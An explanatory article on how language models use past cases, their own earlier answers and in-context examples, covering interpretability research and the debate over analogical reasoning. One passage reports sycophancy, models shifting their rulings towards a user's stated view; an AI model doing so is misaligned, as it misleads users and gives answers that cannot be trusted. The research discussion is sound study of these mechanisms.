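# How language models reason from past cases and stay consistent with their own answers

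## What a model's judgment can rest on: examples, principles and its own earlier answers

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models. People now also use them to make judgments, such as whether a forum post breaks the forum's rules. Often the person asking supplies a few earlier decisions and has the model treat the new case in the same way. Lawyers call this reasoning from precedent, and it is difficult because a new case resembles the old ones in some respects and differs from them in others. A further complication with a language model is that its earlier answers in a conversation become part of the text it works from and can affect its next answer.

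### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token, including instructions, examples and earlier turns of the conversation. The context has a maximum size, called the context window, and the model's own output counts towards it, according to OpenAI's *conversation state* guide. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the process. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, gives the example of "Once upon a", which very probably continues with "time" but could continue with "midnight dreary", as in Poe's poem. The less likely continuation sometimes appears because developers usually have the model choose tokens with some randomness, which they call temperature.

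A model's weights are the numbers that turn a context into probabilities. Training sets the weights, and conversations in ordinary use don't change them. If the same model gives different answers in two conversations, the difference must therefore come from the contexts or from the random choice of tokens. The weights stay fixed even during in-context learning, when a model picks up a task or a pattern from a few examples in the context.

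In pretraining, developers train the model on a large amount of general text, adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe its two usual forms in *Position*. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of an input x and a desired output y, and adjust the weights to maximize the sum of log p(y given x) over all the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and developers adjust the weights to raise the expected score. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with suitable responses, and Pres and colleagues note that the ability it produces extends beyond the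 formats in the training material. Chat assistants also learn a particular layout. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns, and the model produces the next assistant turn from the turns before it.

Developers also use fine-tuning to try to give a model values. In Caputo's example, someone asks a model for an anthrax recipe. The most probable continuation might well be the recipe, but the training is meant to make the model refuse. Developers may write down the values they want and use these principles to guide the training or include them in the model's instructions. The model's trained values are the dispositions that training produces in its weights, and these may or may not match the written principles.

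### Analogy and precedent

An analogy compares two things and picks out respects in which they are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T plausibly has Q or something like it. For example, in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. Since the Earth supports life, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that those planets do too. If the target is Mars, the analogy is a mapping that pairs the Earth's orbit with the orbit of Mars, the Earth's moon with the moons of Mars, and so on.

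The strength of an argument from analogy depends on how features of the source case are connected. If having a moon has nothing to do with supporting life, then the fact that Earth and Mars both have moons is no reason to expect life on Mars, and adding more irrelevant similarities would not strengthen the argument. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling good analogies from bad ones. So there is no general standard for judging whether a language model has validly extended a pattern from old cases to a new one.

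A precedent is a decided past case that serves as a reason for deciding a new one the same way. Caputo, who compares models with judges, uses an old definition of it as a case that "may be taken as an example or rule for subsequent cases". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, which applies when two cases are the same, from analogy, which applies when they are only similar. But no two cases are identical, so calling them the same means that they match in the respects that matter, and showing this still requires a mapping between them. It therefore does little harm to treat precedent as analogy with authority added.

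A past decision has theoretical authority if the way the court reached it gives good reason to believe it was correct. It also has practical authority if later courts must follow it because the earlier court decided it. Precedents have strong practical authority in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where a later court must follow even a decision it thinks is wrong, unless it has the power to overrule that decision.

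In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), for example, the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle she had no opportunity to examine. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. Another court declined to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. Lawyers call it distinguishing when a court declines to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a way that matters.

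Past decisions in a model's context are text that changes the probabilities of the next tokens. They have no practical authority of their own, and they bind the model only if it has been instructed to follow them or its training has made it likely to do so.

### A post that three past decisions leave open

Suppose a neighbourhood forum uses an assistant to moderate posts. The operator (whoever set the assistant up) has pasted three decisions by human moderators into its context. Then a fourth post arrives.

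| Post | Contact details it gives | Subject of the complaint | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A neighbour's home address | Loud parties | Remove |
| Second | A plumbing firm's office address | A botched repair | Keep |
| Third | A tenant's private mobile number | An unpaid loan between friends | Remove |
| Fourth | The home address of a plumber who works from home | A botched repair | ? |

The three decisions form a small case base, the collection of precedents available for the ruling. One pattern that fits all of them is that posts giving private contact details come down. Another is that complaints about paid work stay up and private quarrels come down. The two patterns give opposite results for the fourth post. Legal theorists call a feature that counts towards one outcome a factor. Here the home address is a factor for removing the post, and the complaint about paid work is a factor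 for keeping it. No earlier post had both. A model that has extracted a pattern from these examples has in effect chosen between the two, and the examples give no basis for that choice.

A stated principle might settle the matter instead. If the operator's instructions include the sentence "No post should bring strangers to anyone's front door", the fourth post should come down. Without such an instruction, the model still has its trained values. If its fine-tuning rewarded care with personal information, it may lean towards removal even if nothing in its context mentions privacy. An observer could not tell from the ruling alone whether the instruction or the training had produced it. Deleting the instruction and asking the model again would help to distinguish the two.

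The assistant can also draw on what it has already said. Suppose a moderator asked it ten minutes earlier whether a person who trades from home counts as a business, and it answered "Yes". If the plumber is therefore a business, the fourth post looks much more like the second, which stayed up. But the earlier answer was not a ruling on any post, and the moderator may have had something quite different in mind.

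To compare such influences, researchers usually measure how far a model leans towards one answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Here it would be ln(p(Remove) / p(Keep)). Zero means that both are equally likely. A value of 2 means odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, which is an 88 per cent probability of Remove if Remove and Keep are the only answers considered. Suppose that the earlier "Yes" lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0.5. The probability of Remove then falls from 88 to 62 per cent. The same drop of 1.5 starting from 6 would lower it only from 99.8 to 98.9 per cent, so a real influence on a confident model can be almost invisible in its rulings and still show in the log-odds. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measures yes/no answers this way, after adding together the probabilities of different spellings of each word, such as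 "Yes" and "yes".

### The model's own turn is text

A human moderator who said "Yes" ten minutes ago remembers saying it and probably remembers why, whereas the assistant has only the transcript. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who send requests to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, so each request must carry the full history of the conversation, including Claude's previous answers. (An optional beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side between requests.) The guide adds that programmers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. An earlier "Yes" in the transcript could therefore have come from the same model, another model or a programmer, and the model's next-token probabilities would not differ as long as the tokens in the context were the same.

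A model's earlier answers are an unusual basis for judgment because the model reads them as input, just as it reads the three decisions the operator pasted in or an example written by somebody else. The only difference is that its "Yes" is labelled as an assistant turn. Chat models are trained on labelled turns, so they may well treat text under that label differently from text under another.

The record of a model's earlier answers may also lack the reasons for them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide explains that some Claude models drop the reasoning of earlier turns from the context while others keep it. In the multi-turn example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the inputs and outputs carry over between steps but the reasoning does not, although OpenAI now also offers an option to carry the available reasoning forward on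 models that support it. Without the earlier reasoning, the model can see that it answered "Yes" but not whether that answer rested on tax or privacy considerations. A court reading a precedent is normally better off, because the judgment includes the earlier court's reasoning.

According to the encyclopedia entry on precedent, individuals, unlike courts, do not ordinarily regard their own past decisions as binding. They may use an earlier decision as a shortcut to the right answer, but they reconsider the question if they come to doubt it. The exceptions are special circumstances, such as when somebody has relied on the decision. If the moderator has since told a dozen tradesmen that the forum will treat them as businesses, there is a reason to stand by the "Yes" even if it was doubtful. Without such circumstances, the "Yes" should count only as evidence about the right ruling, and a "Yes"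 that a programmer typed in is poor evidence even of what the model would have concluded.

It is hard to measure how much the earlier answer affects the later one, because the same weights normally produce both. If the assistant answers "Yes" and then keeps the post, both may come from one disposition to regard traders as businesses, and the "Yes" in the transcript may have contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of the first answer, Armstrong writes it into the model's turn, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and leaves every other token before the second answer unchanged. Any difference in the log-odds of the second answer must then come from that one word. Armstrong calls this influence self-commitment, but acknowledges that an answer the model generated itself might have a different effect from one that an experimenter inserted.

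### Kinds of consistency

A model is consistent within a context when its answer agrees with what it has already said in the same conversation. The assistant would be inconsistent in this sense if it told the moderator that a person trading from home is a business, then removed the fourth post on the grounds that the plumber is a private individual, not a business.

Consistency across contexts is agreement between answers to related questions in separate conversations. Suppose two moderators submit the fourth post, each in a new conversation. The assistant rules Keep for the moderator who says she would leave it up, and Remove for the other, who gives no opinion. Neither conversation contains a contradiction, so the inconsistency is visible only when someone compares the two. Pres and colleagues make this point about sycophancy, the tendency of models to shift their answers towards the user's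 views. They trace such failures to the ordinary training objectives described above, which score each response on its own input without comparing it with responses to related inputs.

A model can be consistent within each conversation but inconsistent between conversations. If an assistant chooses between two rulings on the fourth post with equal probability the first time a moderator asks, then sticks to its choice for the rest of the conversation, it will always agree with itself within that conversation. Two separate conversations will agree only half the time. Pressing the assistant to stand by its earlier answers would not improve agreement between conversations, because the first answer in each has no earlier answer to stand by.

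*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different method, called "self-consistency", for problems with a fixed set of possible answers. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many solutions to the same question, and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B model solved 74.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against 56.5 per cent when it gave a single solution by always choosing the most likely next token. The model generates each solution without the others in its context, so none can influence the rest, and the vote does not make the model any more likely to give the same answer next time.

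Voting works on mathematics partly because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are spread over many values. When the only choices are Remove and Keep, every mistake is the same wrong answer. If the assistant has a 60 per cent chance of ruling wrongly on the plumber's post, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The term "self-consistency" can refer to this voting, but Pres and colleagues use it for coherence between a model's responses to different inputs, so a paper with the term in its title may concern either.

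## How a model extracts a pattern from examples in its context

A model's weights don't change while it processes three decisions pasted into its context, so any pattern it extracts from them exists only in the numbers it computes along the way. In models with public weights, researchers can record these numbers, overwrite some of them and see how the output changes.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, then

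h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓ,j)

Here m_ℓ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, and a_(ℓ,j) is the output of attention head j. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

A past decision can affect a new one only through attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and the more closely a key matches, the more weight the head gives to the value at the same position as that key. The head's output is the weighted average of the values. Large models have thousands of heads. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

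### Induction heads

An early proposal was that in-context learning is mostly a kind of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a forum thread mentions "Tamsin Okoro" and later repeats "Tamsin", and each name is a single token. The head in the earlier layer records, at the position of "Okoro", that the preceding token was "Tamsin". At the second "Tamsin", the query of the induction head, in the later layer, matches that record, so the head gives most of its attention to "Okoro" and makes "Okoro" more likely as the next token. In general, after a sequence [A][B] … [A], an induction head raises the probability of [B]. This works for any two tokens, even a pair that never occurred together in training.

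Literal copying would not help the forum's assistant much, because no two posts match word for word. But Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar circuits might also complete patterns approximately. If [A*][B*] appears in the context and [A] resembles [A*], the circuit would raise the probability of a [B] that resembles [B*]. A past post with a tenant's mobile number came with the ruling "Remove", so a new post with another person's mobile number would make "Remove" more likely.

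The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was strong only in small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed during a short period early on, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlations and rated their evidence as "medium".

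### Task vectors and function vectors

A model can complete "hot → cold, up → down, big →" with "small" even though "small" appears nowhere in the context, so copying explains this poorly. In 2023 two groups independently found that models compress such examples into a vector that represents the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called it a task vector in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and Todd, Li and colleagues called their version a function vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

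To extract a task vector, a researcher runs the model on some examples followed by a query and saves the model's internal state at the last arrow. The researcher then gives the model a different query with no examples and inserts the saved vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines the model as having formed a task vector if it now performs about as well as it does with the examples, and better than it does with neither the examples nor the vector. The vector has no information about the new query because it comes from a prompt with a different one.

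Todd and colleagues built their vector from individual attention heads. For each task, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, they averaged every head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. A head carried information about the task if this raised the probability of the right answer. They selected the ten heads with the largest average effect from the 448 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (weights). The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs.

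On six simple tasks, Llama 2 70B answered 8.2 per cent of queries correctly without examples. Adding each task's function vector about a third of the way through the layers raised this to 83.8 per cent. Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model could answer with ten examples in its context, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Function vectors also worked in ordinary prose. When GPT-J continued sentences beginning "When I think of the word x, it usually means", it produced the opposite of x in 0.3 per cent of cases without the antonym vector and 67.7 per cent with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues took this to mean that the vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

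It is less clear how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples' representations. If so, the vector would be more like a blend of past cases than a rule extracted from them.

### Which heads matter in larger models

Induction heads and function vectors were now rival explanations of the same ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both mechanisms, then disabled (or "ablated") the highest-scoring ones by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They then measured the models' accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

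The top 2 per cent of heads for each mechanism did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But the top function-vector heads also had higher induction scores than around 90 to 95 per cent of all heads, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector scores. Ablating a large group of induction heads could therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

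To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two ablations had similar effects.

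These results revise the earlier account but don't simply contradict it, because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning differently, as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for this measure in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. A person who gives a model past decisions and asks for a ruling on a new case relies on the ability that Yin and Steinhardt measured with their ten-example tasks.

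The two mechanisms may also be related in how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads into induction heads. They conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

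### Rules over abstract variables

Some patterns hold whatever words they contain. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts like this one:

- lamp crow lamp
- fig tent fig
- sofa mint …

The third word repeats the first (ABA), so the answer is "sofa". In other prompts, the third word repeats the second (ABB). The words were random and the examples had none in common, so neither word associations nor literal copying would give the answer. After two examples, Meta's Llama3-70B was right 95 per cent of the time.

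Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the second "lamp" attend to the first "lamp". They pass on mainly the position of the match within the example rather than the word itself, which marks the second "lamp" as having role A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each example. Both words have role A, so the heads predict that the next word will too. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to the word in the query with that role, "sofa", and pass it to the output.

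They tested this by activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of the model into another. Compare "lamp crow lamp" with "crow lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but the final "lamp" has role A in one and role B in the other. Yang and colleagues ran the model on both kinds of prompt and copied the outputs of particular heads from the ABB run into the ABA run. If these outputs carry the role, the answer should shift from "sofa" towards "mint". They scored the shift as

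s = (logit of "mint" − logit of "sofa") after patching − (logit of "mint" − logit of "sofa") before patching

where a logit is the raw score that a model turns into a probability. The shift occurred when they patched early layers at the last word of each example, and again when they patched middle layers at the end of the prompt. To find the retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the two words in the query, and in that test the effect came from later layers. All this fits the three-stage account. Ablation supported it too: the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero as they removed the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types. With low-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to get the same result.

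Attention heads' symbolic induction scores correlated only weakly with their ordinary induction scores (0.13) but strongly with their function-vector scores (0.82). This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding and comes from a model ten times the size of their largest. It also suggests that a function vector in this task might contain a prediction about the role of the next word. However, the evidence comes from one model and two very simple rules. The outputs of the abstraction heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the variables were not completely abstract.

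In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same kind of rule to find out where such mechanisms come from. Symbol abstraction heads appeared again, but the models applied the rule to the query differently. They kept the two query words in separate parts of the residual stream and, depending on the rule, rotated the vector so that the right word ended up in the part that determines the output. This makes the abstraction stage look more general than the other two.

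Li and Webb also measured how much a model relied on abstract roles. They replaced the average internal signal for role A with the one for role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to match. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this flip rate was 5 per cent in models trained on two rules and 95 per cent in models trained on ten. In another experiment, they varied how many of the words always had the same role in training. The flip rate was 98 per cent when none did and close to zero when all did. Yet the models trained with only fixed roles scored near the maximum on test prompts that resembled the training material, because they had learned which role went with each word. Testing them only on familiar material would therefore not have revealed that they lacked the abstract rule.

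The architecture mattered much less. The flip rate remained high when Li and Webb removed transformer features that seemed useful for symbolic processing, and even multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, showed the same signs of abstraction. Li and Webb concluded that varied training data is the main cause of the abstraction.

### From repeated words to concepts

The forum's rulings depend on concepts such as "home address" and "business", not on repeated words. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a task somewhat closer to those rulings. The context pairs descriptions with words and ends with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model has to supply the word. Llama-3.1 70B got about 75 per cent right after one example and 88 per cent after 24.

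They found that from the middle layers onwards, much of the relevant information lay in a subspace, a limited set of directions within the residual stream. The arrangement of concepts in this subspace stayed much the same from layer to layer, and it became more similar across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew.

To test whether the model uses this subspace, Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt and then restored only the part of the internal state that lay in the subspace. They measured how much of the right word's lost log-probability this recovered. At the best layers, around the middle of the model, recovery was about 91 per cent after they corrupted the descriptions in the examples, 88 per cent for the words in the examples, and 98 per cent for the new description. Random subspaces of the same size recovered far less.

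Up to about layer 38 of 80, the important attention heads attended mostly to the examples and helped to build the subspace. Beyond about layer 40, the important heads attended more to the new description. So the model seems to build a representation from the examples first and then use it for the query.

The model doesn't rely only on this subspace to reach the answer. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, but performance did not collapse. Xu and colleagues' method favours information that is linear and shared between layers, so it could miss other kinds. They got comparable results on four other tasks, including antonyms and capitals, but haven't established whether the mechanism extends to complex real-world judgments.

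### Examples as evidence

Locating heads and subspaces doesn't tell us how many examples a model needs before it follows a pattern. For this, researchers have described in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in which examples are evidence about a latent concept. The latent concept, c, is a pattern that the model could be following but that the context does not state. If the context is x, the probability of an answer y is

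p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x), where p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

The prior, p(c), is how strongly the model favours the concept before it has any examples. The likelihood, p(x | c), is how probable the examples would be if the concept were the right one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare a concept c with its complement c′, which covers everything else. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

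log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

In words, the final log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts with log-odds of −3 for a pattern, a probability of about 0.05, and that each example that fits the pattern adds 0.8. After three examples the log-odds are −3 + 2.4 = −0.6, and the probability is about 0.35. After four they are 0.2, which gives 0.55, and after six they are 1.8, which gives 0.86. Every example adds the same amount of evidence, but the first raises the probability by only 5 percentage points and the fourth by 20. A model's output can therefore seem unaffected by the first few examples and then switch quite suddenly to following the pattern.

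Real models depart from this straight sum because later examples add less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues model this by writing the log-odds after N matching examples as

b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the prior log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. If α is zero, the formula reduces to the straight sum. The table uses the same prior of −3 and the same γ of 0.8, with an invented α of 0.25 for the discounted version.

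| Examples | Straight sum: log-odds | Straight sum: probability | Discounted: log-odds | Discounted: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −1.18 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.74 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.82 |

The two versions give the same log-odds after one example and diverge after that. The tenth example adds only 0.34 to the discounted log-odds. The model begins to favour the pattern at the crossover point, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With these numbers, the discount raises N* from 3.75 examples to about 5.8.

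Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also used activation steering, adding a vector for the persona to the residual stream. In their account, steering changes the prior by adding a·m to the log-odds, where m is the steering strength and a is a constant. In the invented example, steering that added 1.5 to the log-odds would lower the discounted crossover from 5.8 examples to about 2.3. Near the crossover, a small change in the steering or the number of examples can produce a large change in behaviour.

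For Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues held out from the fitting. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The formula also fitted a task with swapped sentiment labels, where the correlation was 0.96. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve but switched after only a few examples.

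A good fit doesn't prove that the model is doing Bayesian inference. The formula has four adjustable parameters for each model and dataset, and other S-shaped curves might fit nearly as well. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so the formula may not predict the model's response to a particular set of past decisions. The formula fails under very strong steering, when the probability of either answer drifts towards one half no matter how many examples the context contains.

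Even so, the Bayesian account helps explain why the three forum decisions don't settle how to rule on the plumber's post. If each ruling is equally likely under the contact-details pattern and the paid-work pattern, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. More decisions of the same kinds would add nothing, and the choice between the patterns would depend on the prior or on other evidence in the context. The assistant's earlier "Yes" could be such evidence, since Armstrong treats a model's own answer as evidence in this sense and finds that it also produces a direction in the residual stream.

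## How well models carry a relation over to unfamiliar material

Two cases can resemble each other on the surface, because they share words and topics, or in structure, because the same relations hold between their parts. Suppose the forum's moderators have removed a post that gave a neighbour's home address in a complaint about loud parties. One new post invites all neighbours to a party and gives the address of the hall. Another mentions that the writer's former partner trains at the Mill Lane gym every Tuesday at seven. The invitation shares "neighbour", "party" and "address" with the removed post. The gym post shares almost no words with the removed post, but both would let strangers find a private person. A model that relied on surface similarity would remove the invitation and keep the gym post, while one that relied on structure would remove the gym post and keep the invitation.

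Structure-mapping theory, a long-established psychological account of analogy, holds that an analogy maps a source onto a target by preserving relations ahead of surface features (summarized in *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026). A near analogy links cases that also look alike, and a far analogy links cases from different domains. With familiar material, matching on surface features and matching on relations often give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. Researchers have therefore looked for problems that keep the relation and change everything else.

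### GPT-3 against undergraduates

The current debate began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on four kinds of analogy problem. They tested the model zero-shot, which means without training it on the task or showing it solved examples. One kind of problem used strings of letters:

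- a b c d → a b c e
- i j k l → ?

Most people answer "i j k m", because the first line replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Harder versions require the solver to generalize the rule. If the target is "i i j j k k l l", for example, both letters in the last pair have to change. Other versions move to a different subject, as in "a b c → a b d; cold cool warm → ?"

GPT-3 did better than the average of the 57 students who took the letter-string test, with odds of a correct answer 1.76 times theirs. It also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as the students (a correlation of 0.7 across problem types). On the Digit Matrices, 3 × 3 grids of digits with one missing entry to work out, its odds were 1.88 times those of 40 students. Webb and colleagues had invented the matrices for the study, so these problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They concluded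 that large language models had learned to reason by analogy without being directly trained to. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025), a replication with the open-weights model Mixtral-8x7B, confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the Digit Matrices effects.

### Changing the alphabet

The alphabet is among the most common sequences in any large collection of text, so success with letter strings might depend on familiarity. Wu, Qiu and colleagues had proposed a test for this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They changed one of a task's usual assumptions, for example by asking for arithmetic in base 9, and called the result a counterfactual task. A model should do about as well on the new version as on the old one if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure is tied to the usual conditions.

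Hodel and West applied the idea to letter strings in *Response* (2023), using this shuffled alphabet:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The problem above might then become:

- b f z t → b f z n
- p d i c → ?

The first line again replaces the last letter with the next one, because n comes straight after t in this alphabet. The letter after c is s, so the answer is "p d i s". A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer "p d i d", and one who took the rule to be "change the last letter to n" would answer "p d i n". When Hodel and West combined the shuffled alphabet with larger steps between letters, GPT-3 matched people on only two of the six types of problem, removing a repeated letter and sorting.

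Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger and more systematic test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

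| Solver | No generalization | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

The first column matters most for the dispute. On these simplest problems, people did about equally well whichever alphabet they had, while the models did worse with altered alphabets and worst with symbols. On harder problems the contrast shrank, mainly because people did badly too. (GPT-3's 33.3 per cent flatters it, since OpenAI withdrew the model before Lewis and Mitchell could give it the symbol problems in that column.)

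Lewis and Mitchell also altered the Digit Matrices. In the original problems, the missing entry is always the last one, so the answer is also the natural continuation of the text. When they put the gap in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, although it could easily locate the gap. People scored 72 per cent on the original problems and 77 per cent when the gap was moved. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or to people's, so unfamiliar symbols do not always cause a failure.

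### Was the difficulty only in counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. They argued that a model has to convert each letter into its position in the list to solve such a problem, and that language models are known to be bad at counting. If so, GPT-4 might understand the analogy and fail only at converting the letters.

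Webb and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used the code to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. In the example above, b f z t becomes 6 7 8 9 and b f z n becomes 6 7 8 10. The target p d i c is 21 22 23 24, so the answer is 21 22 23 25, or p d i s. With code, GPT-4's accuracy was not detectably different from people's. Without it, GPT-4 got 21.7 per cent right. The code-writing version got 22.5 per cent when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code and not from another difference between the versions. Reasoning step by step in words helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still scored well below people.

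Lewis and Mitchell did not accept that the problems require counting, since a solver can see that s follows c in an altered alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They had also tested whether the models understood the altered alphabets by asking which letter came before or after a given one. For letters that had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97 per cent of the time. Lewis and Mitchell argued that the test was meant to measure whether a solver can apply an abstract idea such as "next" in a new setting, and that turning letters into numbers avoids this. Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 came up with this recasting itself.

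The two sides' checks seem contradictory because they measure different steps. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbour. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters no more than two places apart and asked for the interval between them. GPT-4 was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing within that range. To complete an analogy, the solver has to recognize how t is related to n, then find the letter related to c in the same way. GPT-4 could evidently do the second step when someone named the relation, but it seems to have struggled to recognize the relation from the example.

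Whether that counts as a failure of analogy depends on whether analogy includes finding the relation or only applying it. If it only includes applying it, the reply succeeds, because GPT-4 could transfer a relation once code had made it explicit. But in most uses of past cases, the model has to find the relation itself, and that is much of the work. The code experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could solve these problems with code, and that its failure without code was not a general inability to map one string onto another. It doesn't show that GPT-4 alone could apply an unfamiliar relation to new material.

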